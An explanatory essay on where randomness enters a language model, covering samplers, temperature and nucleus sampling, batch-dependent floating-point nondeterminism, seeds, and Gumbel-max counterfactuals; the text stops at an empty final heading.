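# Where randomness lives in a language model: the network, the sampler and the bearer of beliefs and decisions

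## How a language model turns a prompt into words

A large language model is a computer system that produces text by continuing it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on one. A neural network, with billions of numbers fixed by training, takes in the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next word. A short program called the sampler then uses a random number to pick one of those words. The system adds the word to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The random choice of words is the main reason the same assistant often gives different answers to the same question. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how much this division between network and sampler matters for what such a system believes or decides, if it does either.

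### From text to probabilities

The network works on tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A preliminary step splits the text into these tokens. According to Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, the full list of tokens, called the vocabulary, has somewhere between ten thousand and a hundred thousand entries.

Given the prompt "For lunch she had", a language model first turns each token into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers that also encodes the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information between positions, so that the vector for "had" comes to depend on "lunch" and "she" as well. A mask keeps each position from drawing on later positions, because otherwise the network could "predict" a word in its training text by copying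 it. Another operation then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the vector at the final position serves as a summary of the whole text so far. To score each token in the vocabulary, the network multiplies this vector entry by entry with the token's own vector and adds up the products. The sum is the token's score, or "logit".

A forward pass is one run from text to scores, and it involves no randomness. Aboulalaâ describes the network as a deterministic map, meaning that the same text and the same trained numbers, known as weights, always produce the same scores. This is true of the mathematics, but real hardware departs from it slightly.

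Now suppose that the vocabulary held only three words, "soup", "bread" and "fish", and that the forward pass gave them scores of 2, 1 and 0. Scores can be any numbers at all, negative ones included, so they cannot serve as probabilities directly. A formula known as the softmax converts them:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, p_i is its probability, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called the temperature. With T at 1, the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. They add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the next-token distribution of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 100 to all three scores would not change the distribution, because it depends only on the differences between scores. Since an exponential is never zero, every token in a real vocabulary has some chance of appearing, even one that would make no sense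 in context.

The temperature, T, widens or narrows the gaps between the tokens' scores. Setting T = 0.5 doubles the gaps and makes the most likely token even more likely, while T = 2 halves them and makes the probabilities more even.

| Temperature | soup | bread | fish | Word at random number 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | soup |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | bread |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | bread |

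(Two of the rows add up to 1.01 because of rounding.)

### The draw

The last column depends on how the sampler picks a word. The sampler in effect lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1. At T = 1, "soup" covers the stretch from 0 to 0.67, "bread" runs from there to 0.91, and "fish" covers the rest. The sampler then takes a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and returns the word whose stretch contains it. If the number is 0.70, the word is "bread". At T = 0.5, with the same network, prompt and random number, the word is "soup", because its stretch now reaches 0.87.

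Aboulalaâ compares the random number to a dart that someone throws blindly at the line. It hits each piece with a probability equal to the piece's length, so over many throws each word comes up in its due proportion. All the knowledge of language has gone into the lengths of the pieces. The dart contains none. (In practice the dart is usually itself the output of a calculation, which starts from a number called a seed.)

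The sampler can also make the draw with the Gumbel-max trick, which Aboulalaâ describes as the efficient choice on the parallel chips that run these systems. It adds a separate piece of random noise to every score and takes the highest total. If each piece of noise equals −log(−log U), where U is a fresh random number between 0 and 1, the odds are identical to those of the dart. Say the three values of U are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5. The noise is then −0.19, 1.50 and 0.37, the totals are 1.81, 2.50 and 0.37, and "bread" wins despite its lower score. Because this method skips the division in the softmax, a system can draw faithfully from the next-token distribution without computing the probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. This matters for the claim that a model's probabilities are its opinions, though the system still computes the scores, from which the probabilities follow.

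### The generation loop

Once the sampler has drawn "bread", the word is added to the text, and the network's next input is "For lunch she had bread". The most likely next word might now be "and". If the sampler had drawn "soup" instead, the next distribution would have been different. The network processes the drawn token in the same way as the tokens the user typed, and every later distribution depends on it.

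The mathematician Kontorovich (2025), in *The Shape of Math To Come*, similarly describes a language model as a function from a text to a probability distribution over the next token, and a chatbot as a program built on top of that function. The chatbot picks a token, appends it to the text and calls the function again, until a special token signals the end. Kontorovich stresses that the randomness accumulates, "random upon random upon random", because each draw changes the odds for all the later ones.

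The network processes the prompt more quickly than it generates the reply. The prompt's tokens are all known in advance, so the network can work on every position at once, and the sampler draws nothing during this stage. The reply is generated one token at a time, because each forward pass depends on the previously drawn token. A thousand-token reply therefore takes about a thousand passes and a thousand draws.

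The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If "and" has a probability of 0.9 after "bread", then "bread and" has a probability of 0.24 × 0.9, or about 0.22. Aboulalaâ points out that a sampler that draws one token at a time, at temperature 1 and with no further adjustment, produces each complete text with exactly the probability given by this product, without having to look ahead.

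### Why not always take the likeliest word?

A sampler could also skip the dart and return the top-scoring token every time. This is called greedy decoding. It is also called temperature zero, because the top-scoring token's probability approaches 1 as T approaches 0. Setting T = 0 in the formula would mean dividing by zero, so programs treat it as a special case. In the example, greedy decoding always gives "soup".

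Greedy decoding has an obvious flaw and a surprising one. The obvious flaw is that it considers only the next word. Suppose many words could follow "soup", and the most probable of them has a probability of only 0.3. The most probable pair starting with "soup" then has a probability of 0.67 × 0.3, or 0.20, which is less than the 0.22 for "bread and". Greedy decoding picks "soup" first, so it misses the more probable pair. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several of the most probable partial texts at each step. It works well for tasks like translation, where the input largely determines what the output should be.

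*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, a 2020 paper by Ari Holtzman and colleagues, argued that highly probable text tends to be bad text. Programs that searched for the most probable continuation produced bland prose and fell into loops. Aboulalaâ explains that a likely phrase, once written, changes the context in a way that makes the same phrase likely again. Ordinary writing also doesn't use the most probable word at every step. If the top word had a probability of 0.67 each time, a hundred words drawn according to the model's probabilities would all be top words about four times in a billion billion attempts. Wholly predictable text also carries almost no information, and people seldom write it on purpose.

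Drawing from the full distribution, by contrast, risks picking an unsuitable token. There are tens of thousands of these, and although each has a tiny probability, together they may hold a few per cent of the total. If they hold 3%, the figure Aboulalaâ uses as an illustration, the sampler is practically certain to pick at least one over 500 tokens, and everything that follows has to continue from that mistake. The usual remedy is to remove the tail of low-probability tokens before the draw.

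Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. With k = 2 in the example, "fish" drops out, "soup" rises to 0.73 and "bread" to 0.27, and the random number 0.70 now gives "soup" even at temperature 1. A fixed k is a problem because the number of good continuations varies from text to text. "The capital of France is" has one, so any k above 1 lets in bad ones, while "The story begins with" may have hundreds, most of which the same k excludes.

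Holtzman and colleagues' solution was top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The number of tokens kept varies with the text and with the temperature, which samplers conventionally apply first. With p = 0.85, the sampler keeps "soup" and "bread" at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 it keeps only "soup", so the choice is no longer random. At temperature 2 it keeps all three tokens.

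Some of this is out of date. Holtzman and colleagues studied networks trained only to predict text. Developers now also train their assistants on human judgements of the replies. Aboulalaâ notes that this concentrates the probabilities on the preferred kinds of answer, so the sampler presumably has less of a tail to cut. Beam search has disappeared from conversational systems, and the norm in 2026 is a random draw with a temperature and a top-p cut. The Chinese developer DeepSeek is unusual in publishing its values, a temperature of 0.6 and a p of 0.95. It advises users to keep the temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 to avoid endless repetition or incoherence. The makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not disclose their settings.

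### Who can still change the settings

For years, programmers who paid for access to a leading model could set the temperature, and usually top-p as well. Anthropic has now largely ended this. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* requires programmers to leave temperature, top-p and top-k out of requests to its newest models. They can instead choose a level of "effort", which governs how deeply the model reasons before it answers. According to Anthropic's technical reference page *Class*, models released after Claude Opus 4.6 accept only a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of at least 0.99, and they do not accept top-k. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warned in October that any of the three settings can cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, cheap model. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still takes other values, though a note from November adds that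 text from such requests may lack the company's watermark.

Other companies restrict sampling settings less consistently. OpenAI introduced the restriction with its reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on the company's developer forum from early 2026, before GPT-6, includes a user's table of which models accept which settings. According to the table, reasoning models generally took no sampling settings, but GPT-5.2 accepted temperature and top-p when the programmer set its reasoning to "none". In May 2026 the documentation for Kimi, a Chinese family of models, listed both settings as fixed on a model with a thinking mode. Google seems to have kept both settings for longer. In June 2026 a guide to a third-party programming library, TanStack's *Moving Sampling Options into modelOptions*, still had an example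 that set Gemini 3.1 Pro to a temperature of 0.3 and a top-p of 0.9. People who download a model's weights and run it on their own machines can set the sampler however they like.

Aboulalaâ reads the trend as the sampler changing from a setting that users control into a component that developers tune together with the rest of the model. I think this is partly right, and it makes the sampler harder to dismiss as an accessory. But fixing the temperature does not remove the random draw. At a temperature of 1.0, the sampler uses the network's probabilities unaltered and still picks a token at random.

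### Three things called "the model"

The word "model" can mean three things. Sometimes it means the weights, which are numbers stored in a file, as in "the model GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters". Sometimes it means the network, which is the weights together with the computation they define, up to and including the scores, as in "the model gives 'bread' a probability of 0.24". The weights and the network are distinct because, as Aboulalaâ observes, rearranging a network's internal units produces a different set of numbers that defines the same probabilities. And sometimes "the model" means the whole system of network, sampler and generation loop. Only the whole system can have written the word "bread", because the network's output for "For lunch she had" is the same whether the run continues with "bread" or "soup".

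In *Talking About Large Language Models*, the philosopher and computer scientist Murray Shanahan (2022) noted that people had begun to use "large language model" for both the bare model and the systems around it, and argued that philosophical clarity depends on keeping them apart. In his strict usage, the term covers only the architecture and the trained parameters. To hold a conversation, a bare model needs further software to manage the turns, and often a hidden opening text that sets up a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant.

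Separating these terms raises two questions. The first is where the variation comes from when the same prompt leads to different answers. According to Aboulalaâ, the answers differ because two independent simulations of one random process differ, not because the model "reasons differently" the second time. This explanation attributes all of the variation to the draw, but it cannot be quite complete, since Anthropic warns programmers that results are not fully deterministic even at a temperature of zero. The second question is what, if anything, is the bearer of a belief or a decision in such a system. When an assistant asserts something that it would have denied had the random number been 0.60 instead of 0.70, the assertion might belong to the network, which assigned some probability to both answers, or to the whole system, which produced only one of them.

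## Why answers differ even with random choice switched off

The same prompt often leads to different answers even under greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. Anthropic's warning about temperature zero applies to nearly every commercial language model. The variation comes from the arithmetic inside the forward pass.

### Deterministic given what?

A process is deterministic if the same inputs always produce the same output, so whether a language-model server is deterministic depends on what counts as an input. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He with Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) argues that a server can be deterministic for its operator but not for its users, because the operator can see every request the machine is handling, while each user sees only their own.

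Run-to-run determinism means that repeating a computation with the same set of requests on the same machine gives the same result to the last digit. Batch invariance is stricter and requires that a request's result not depend on how many others the machine computes alongside it. Sameness across hardware means that a different chip gives the same result. Ordinary servers usually have run-to-run determinism but lack batch invariance, and even systems built for repeatability seldom guarantee sameness across hardware.

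Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, spell out such a promise for a server they designed:

Y(x, s; C, p, a) = Y(x, s; C′, p′, a′)

Y is the text that comes out, x is the prompt and s is the seed. C stands for the other requests running at the time, p for the request's position among them and a for the order of arrival. Under the equation, C, p and a can change in any way without changing the text, as long as the weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and division of work among the chips stay the same. An upgrade that changes any of these could therefore change the answer without violating the equation.

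### The order of a sum

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of significant digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer kept three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

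Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit format that rounds numbers coarsely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, adding the two small numbers first gives about 1.008, while adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1. In FP32, which has twice as many bits, both orders give the same total. In a more extreme example, Thinking Machines Lab added eight numbers whose true sum is zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

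In a forward pass, each token's score and most of the numbers in earlier layers are sums of thousands of products.

### What changes the order

The usual explanation used to be parallel processing. Language models run on chips called GPUs, which divide a calculation among many cores. If each core added its share to a running total as soon as it finished, the order of the additions would depend on the order in which the cores finished. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a blog post about the company's article of the same name, that he, like many others, had believed something like this.

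Thinking Machines Lab showed that the varying order in which parallel cores finish isn't the main cause. Multiplying the same two large BF16 matrices a thousand times on a GPU gave identical results every time, although many cores were working in parallel. A typical forward pass doesn't use the "atomic add", the GPU operation that adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. It usually has enough separate sums for each core to do whole ones by itself. Where programmers split a sum among cores, they can combine the parts in a fixed order with little loss of speed.

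The order of addition changes because the number of requests changes. A server groups requests into a batch and computes the next token for all of them together, adding new requests and removing finished ones between steps. The GPU programs that carry out each operation, called kernels, divide their work differently depending on the batch size. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a request that needs the sum of four numbers, on a chip with two cores. If the request is alone, the kernel splits the sum to use both cores and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four requests, each core can take whole requests, and the same sum is computed as ((a + b) + c) + d. Both orders are valid, but the rounding can differ.

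A busy server and an idle one may answer the same question differently at temperature zero. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) attributes the differences to the way a request's own numbers are added up, and reports that the content of other users' requests plays no part. According to Thinking Machines Lab, changing server load is the main reason nearly all language-model services vary in their answers, whatever chip they use.

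### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Most rounding differences don't change the text, because greedy decoding depends only on which score is highest. They can change it when the top two scores are almost equal.

Thinking Machines Lab gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens and first differed on Feynman's birthplace. There, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Those 8 can account for at most 8 of the 80 texts, so the other 992 must have split into at least 72 versions later on.

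The lab then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add each request's numbers in the same order at every batch size. All 1,000 answers came out identical, directly confirming the diagnosis.

Queens is part of New York City, so both answers were right. Such flips seldom seem to change the substance of an answer. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* examines a case where they might do harm, by changing whether a model refuses a request. On inspection, only 17 of 63 apparent changes in behaviour under batching were genuine, which implies a rate of 0.16% across all tests.

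Flips are also rare at the level of single tokens. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared batched runs of five open-weight models with a batch-invariant reference, counting only the steps before the two texts first diverged. Between 0.3% and 1.3% of steps flipped. For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of mathematics problems, the rate was 0.48%. In four of the models, the alternative token was always among the top three. In the fifth, a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1, about a tenth of the alternatives ranked below fiftieth, and these are hard to explain as near-ties.

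A long answer probably varies more because it contains more near-ties. Yuan and colleagues write that small errors accumulate over a long answer, but measurements by Chu and colleagues suggest otherwise. Chu and colleagues tracked the intermediate results that the network stores for each token. The deviation from the reference stayed flat until the first flip, then jumped at least twelvefold because the two runs had chosen different words. Correcting only the flipped steps made the texts match again, and this took between one and two and a half corrections per text on average. Gond and colleagues found that hundreds of tokens usually matched before the first difference and hardly any matched after it.

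### How a flip compares with a draw

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) measured the gap between the top two token scores at 32,640 steps of a small Qwen model reading Wikipedia text. Running 32 texts together instead of one at a time changed the top token at 62 steps, or 0.19%. All 62 were among the 4.3% of steps where the gap was below 0.05.

A random draw at temperature 1 can change the chosen token at much larger gaps than batching can. Even where the gap is 1, the sampler picks something other than the top token at least 27% of the time. Applying the softmax to the counts that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty give for each range of gaps shows that the sampler would do so at 21% or more of these steps, over a hundred times as often as batching did. The ratio must be smaller where a model is more certain. On mathematics answers from a tuned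 version of the same model, the median gap was about 6, where the sampler would also nearly always take the top token.

Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, suggest putting both kinds of variation on one scale. A service's background temperature is the temperature at which a perfectly repeatable system would vary as much as the service does when set to zero. To calibrate the scale, they ran a small model on their own equipment and collected 32 short answers to each of 200 questions at a range of temperatures. All the answers to a question were identical at zero, and most were unique at 1. Researchers can then match a service's rate of identical answers to a point on this scale.

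This is a reasonable way to measure the amount of variation, since a very low temperature also changes the outcome only at near-ties, but it is little help in identifying the source. When the sampler draws a token, the odds come from the network's scores. In the Feynman test "New York City" appeared 0.8% of the time, but if its score was nearly level with that of "Queens", a sampler at temperature 1 would have chosen it almost as often as "Queens". The 0.8% is the share of runs in which the batch happened to produce an order of summing that favoured "New York City", not a probability that the network computed. With different traffic, it might have been 40% or zero.

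Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty describe the disturbance as a small set of arithmetic paths rather than as noise. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave exactly the same statistics, apparently because the kernels summed in the same order for all three. When they ran a text alone twice, nothing flipped. Someone who knew everything about the server's load could in principle work out in advance which birthplace an answer would give, but a flip looks like chance to the user, who doesn't know the load.

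Rounding also changes the probabilities. Yuan and colleagues report the most likely next tokens at a point where two greedy runs of the same model diverged. In one run "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The probability of "know" differed by about three percentage points, although the text and the weights were the same. The model's mathematics defines one next-token distribution for each text, but a real machine computes one of several approximations to it.

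### More digits

Flips are less common with higher-precision arithmetic. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding in each of three number formats, using 12 combinations of GPU type (two types), GPU count (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). The table gives the results for a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The last two columns show how far results typically were from the average across the 12 combinations.

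| Format | Bits for the digits | Standard deviation of accuracy | Standard deviation of answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 7 | 9.15 points | 9,190 tokens |
| FP16 | 10 | 5.74 points | 5,990 tokens |
| FP32 | 23 | 0 | 0 |

The 9.15 points amount to only about three problems, because each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which writes much shorter answers, had a standard deviation of only 1.71 points in BF16. On MATH500, a larger set of problems, more than 90% of the reasoning model's answers diverged somewhere in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Its accuracy in BF16 still had a standard deviation of only about one point, so most of those divergences evidently made little difference to the overall score. They do matter to anyone who compares two models from a single run, particularly on a short test.

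FP32 makes the rounding steps smaller, so fewer gaps are narrow enough to flip, but a sum still depends on the order of addition. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the smallest disturbance to the gap was 8 times as large in BF16 as in FP16, and 8,192 times as large in FP16 as in FP32. These ratios match the 2 to the power of 3 and 2 to the power of 13 expected from the table. FP32 roughly doubles the memory and time needed. Yuan and colleagues' compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 for each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and keeps the share of diverging answers below 3.4%.

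A flip rate measured on one machine may not carry over to another, or even to texts of another length. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that, with texts of 512 tokens, a small Qwen model happened to be batch-invariant at every batch size they tried. With 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap at about 54% of steps, while batches of 32 never changed it. Apple's graphics software gave bit-identical results for the same type of operation, which suggests that dependence on the batch results from kernel writers' choices and is not an unavoidable effect of floating-point numbers.

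### Training for wider gaps

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's main aim was to change the network so that near-ties become less common. They added a penalty to the usual training objective:

penalty = max(0, m − g)

Here g is the gap between the top two scores and m is the desired margin. The penalty is zero once g exceeds m. The margin is twice the disturbance that 99.9% of steps stay within, because the top score could fall by that amount while the runner-up rose by the same amount.

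They then trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on school mathematics, with and without the penalty. The penalty cut the number of flips from 197 to 128 and the share of diverging answers from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy fell from 35.9% to 33.1%. Smaller margins reduced accuracy less but prevented fewer flips. The remaining flips occurred at about the same gaps as before, because training doesn't change the rounding. The benefit did not extend to programming problems, and nobody knows yet whether the method would work on a model large enough to be useful.

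The penalty widens the lead of whichever token is already most probable, whether or not it is correct. This makes answers more repeatable by changing the network's probabilities, whereas batch-invariant kernels only keep the order of the computations that produce them the same.

### When the trainer and the generator disagree

Rounding can cause bigger problems during training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, a program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Usually one piece of software generates the answers and another adjusts the weights. They round differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same text, and the model is in effect trained on answers from a slightly different model.

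Thinking Machines Lab tested the effect of this mismatch on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model learning mathematics. Without a correction, the model's reward collapsed partway through training, at about the time the mismatch rose sharply. Training stayed stable with a standard correction, which reweights the training examples to allow for the difference in probabilities. It also stayed stable without the correction when the two programs were made to agree to the last bit. Three runs are too few to establish how often such collapses happen, but they show that differences too small to notice in most answers can matter over hundreds of rounds of training. Repeatable arithmetic also makes training repeatable. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes two independent training runs that produced identical curves.

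### What repeatability costs

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't adapt to the size of the batch. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers in its normal mode, compared with 55 seconds using batch-invariant kernels, or 42 after some improvement. LMSYS, which develops the open-source server SGLang, reduced the average slowdown to about 34%. Over 50 trials of one prompt, SGLang produced as many as 18 different outputs in its normal mode and only one in its deterministic mode.

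Slower kernels can also delay requests that don't need them. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together, only one of which required a repeatable answer. The whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the server's output dropped from 931 tokens a second to 415.

Several designs from 2026 avoid most of this slowdown. Gond and colleagues generate text at full speed, recompute it in groups of fixed size, and go back to the last matching token if the two versions differ. Chu and colleagues recheck a token only when the gap between the top scores is small, which happened in about 19% of steps on Llama-3.1-8B. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone, then pad the batch with dummy entries to keep its size constant. Their server handled 15% to 324% more work than one with batch-invariant kernels.

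People who run their own models can already choose to make answers repeatable. vLLM is a widely used open-source server, and its manual page *Batch Invariance* describes a batch-invariant mode that is still in beta and may be slower. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar mode, which is off by default.

Customers of commercial services have less control. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide says programmers can get "(mostly) deterministic outputs" by setting a seed and keeping everything else the same. But a user on the company's forum reported, in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, that the older of two interfaces listed the seed as deprecated and the newer one had no seed setting. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* says some variation is "not uncommon" even with the same seed and the same reported system configuration. Where the temperature is fixed at 1.0, as it is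 for the model on AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page, a user cannot tell a flip from an ordinary random draw.

SGLang's deterministic mode also works at temperatures above zero. The server computes the Gumbel noise for each draw from a seed, which is 42 unless the programmer chooses another. As long as the hardware, software and settings stay the same, the same prompt and seed give the same text every time. Changing the seed can produce a different, equally repeatable text.

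## The random number as an input, outside or inside the network

A seed makes a random draw repeatable because computers usually use a pseudo-random generator, a program that computes each number from the one before by a fixed rule. A toy version multiplies the last number by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 16. A seed of 7 then gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10 and so on, through all the numbers from 0 to 15 before the series repeats. Dividing by 16 turns each into a number between 0 and 1. In the lunch example, where "soup" had a probability of 0.67, "bread" 0.24 and "fish" 0.09, the seed 7 gives 6/16, or 0.38, which selects "soup". The seed 8 gives 11/16, or 0.69, which selects "bread".

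Real generators have far longer series and scramble the numbers much better, but they are just as mechanical. Given the seed, the sampler is as deterministic as the network. *Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025) therefore treats the random number as an input like the prompt, except that the user normally does not control it. Simmons points out that a coin toss has the same structure, because physics determines how the coin lands once it leaves the hand. People treat the toss as random because they toss the coin in a way that hides whether its starting position leads to heads.

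Treating the draw as an input has practical uses. In *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, Herbold and Lemmerich (2026) ask researchers to state which sources of randomness they hold fixed and which they vary when they measure how uncertain a model's answers are. Someone who wants to know how much the wording of a question matters can fix the seed and change only the wording.

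### Every random process fits this description

It is tempting to conclude that a language model is a peculiar kind of thing, a fixed machine with dice attached. But a theorem known as noise outsourcing extends the same description to anything that responds randomly. Let X be a stimulus and Y the response, with whatever probabilities the system happens to have. Then there is a function f, and a random number U between 0 and 1 that is independent of X, such that

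Y = f(X, U)

has the right probabilities for every X (strictly, for all but a set of cases with probability zero). Nareklishvili, Polson and Sokolov (2025), in *Generative Modeling*, credit the result to the probabilist Olav Kallenberg and note that its conditions hold for most kinds of data in statistics.

When the possible responses form a list, the proof only needs the dart from the first section, with U as the point where it lands. The responses can be whole texts instead of tokens. If every possible reply to a prompt gets a stretch as long as its probability, a single random number picks the entire reply, with no other randomness. No computer could store the list, but the function exists. *Generalized Engression Models* (2026) likewise states that one random number is enough to generate an outcome with many dimensions, though the function may be highly discontinuous, meaning that a tiny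 change in the number can change the outcome completely.

The equation also fits a person ordering lunch, a roulette wheel and a decaying atom. So the fact that a language model fits it does not show that the model chooses any less than a person does, or that its randomness is any less its own. Nor does it show that people are deterministic machines supplied with random numbers. As Nareklishvili and colleagues stress, the theorem establishes only that a suitable function exists. It does not provide a way to find the function or justify reading it as a causal account. For example, some f and U would reproduce the atom's statistics, but that does not mean the atom contains a number U.

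Language models are unusual in that the scores and the generator's number are stored in separate places in the computer's memory, and a programmer can read the number, save it or replace it. Nobody knows how to do this with a brain, or whether a brain has anything that corresponds to U. This difference is real, but people know about it from the code, and the mathematics would be the same without it.

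The equation also doesn't specify where the noise, U, enters. It could enter with the prompt, in the middle of the network, or after the network computes the scores. *Probabilistic symmetries and invariant neural networks* (2019) uses the same equation to design neural networks, with the noise as one more input to the function the network computes.

### Noisy tastes or noisy picking

The Gumbel-max trick gives the same odds as the dart but adds the noise to the scores. In the first section, the scores were 2, 1 and 0 and the noise was −0.19, 1.50 and 0.37, so "bread" won with the highest total, 2.50.

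The probabilities can be explained by giving each word an alarm clock that rings at random moments, with an average rate equal to the exponential of the word's score. The clock for "soup" rings 7.39 times an hour on average, the one for "bread" 2.72 times and the one for "fish" once. The sampler picks whichever word's clock rings first. Together the clocks average 11.11 rings an hour, of which 7.39 are for "soup", so "soup" rings first with a probability of 7.39/11.11, or 0.67, which is its softmax probability. Adding Gumbel noise to the scores and picking the highest total is equivalent, because each word's total equals minus the logarithm of the time at which its clock first rings. In the example, the clocks for "soup", "bread" and "fish" first ring after 0.16, 0.08 and 0.69 hours, so "bread" rings first and has the highest total.

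Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, give a full proof and connect the trick with an older debate about human choice. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that every option has a stable value for a person, that a random fluctuation shifts this value on each occasion, and that the person chooses the option whose shifted value is highest. Economists call such models random utility models. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce started instead from the axiom that the odds between two options should not depend on what else is on offer. It follows that each option has a fixed weight and a person picks it with a probability proportional to that weight. The softmax is Luce's rule, with the exponentials of the scores as weights.

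In 1977 John Yellott showed that when the fluctuations are independent and all follow the same distribution, Thurstone's model reproduces Luce's rule exactly for three or more options if and only if that distribution is the Gumbel.

Suppose a regular at a café orders soup on 67% of days, bread on 24% and fish on 9%. On Thurstone's account, the customer's cravings vary and the customer always orders what appeals most that day. On Luce's account, the customer's tastes stay the same and each order is a weighted lottery. We can't tell from the orders, however many we record, whether the randomness is in the cravings or in the choice. Taking fish off the menu doesn't help, because both accounts then predict soup on 73% of days.

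The same holds for someone who sees only a language model's text, although an engineer can check the code. The dart picks at random and leaves the scores unchanged, as in Luce's account, while the Gumbel sampler adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest, as in Thurstone's. A company could switch from the dart to the Gumbel sampler without any user noticing. It would be strange if that switch gave the model fluctuating preferences, which is a reason not to read much psychology into either program.

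### What the same draw would have produced

The two samplers lead to different answers to a certain kind of "what if" question. Suppose the sampler has written "bread" after "For lunch she had", and we ask what it would have written, with the same random input, after "For lunch on Friday she had". If "on Friday" raises the score of "fish" from 0 to 2 and leaves the other scores unchanged, the probabilities become 0.42 for "soup", 0.16 for "bread" and 0.42 for "fish".

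| Sampler and random input | "For lunch she had" | "For lunch on Friday she had" |
|---|---|---|
| Dart at 0.50 | soup | bread |
| Dart at 0.70 | bread | fish |
| Gumbel noise −0.19, 1.50, 0.37 | bread | bread |

In the top row, the word changed from "soup" to "bread" even though the prompt became more favourable to fish. The longer stretch for "fish" pushed the other two towards the start of the line. With the words in another order, the dart would have given a different answer. The Gumbel sampler cannot switch from "soup" to "bread" here, because the totals for those two words are the same under both prompts. Whichever was ahead stays ahead, and only "fish" can overtake it.

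Oberst and Sontag's *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) calls this property counterfactual stability. If p is a word's probability under the old prompt and p′ its probability under the new one, the outcome cannot switch from word a to word b whenever

p′(a) / p(a) ≥ p′(b) / p(b)

The ratio is 0.63 for both "soup" and "bread", so neither can replace the other. For "fish" it is 4.7. Oberst and Sontag prove that the Gumbel method has the property, and note that no data can distinguish the method from any other mechanism with the same probabilities.

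The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the language for such questions, separating causal reasoning into three levels. At the lowest level, people observe which things occur together. At the second, they intervene and see what changes. At the top, they ask how a particular past event would have gone if something had been different. The top level needs a causal model that divides variables into exogenous ones, which come from outside the model, and endogenous ones, which are determined by the other variables through fixed equations. For a language model, the noise is exogenous, and once its value is set, every word of the reply is determined.

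The division between the equations and the noise is partly a matter of convention. Aboulalaâ divides the sampler's work into reshaping the distribution (with a temperature or a top-p cut) and drawing from it. Ravfogel and colleagues count the reshaping as part of the forward pass, since it involves no chance, and leave only the noise outside.

#### Replaying the noise

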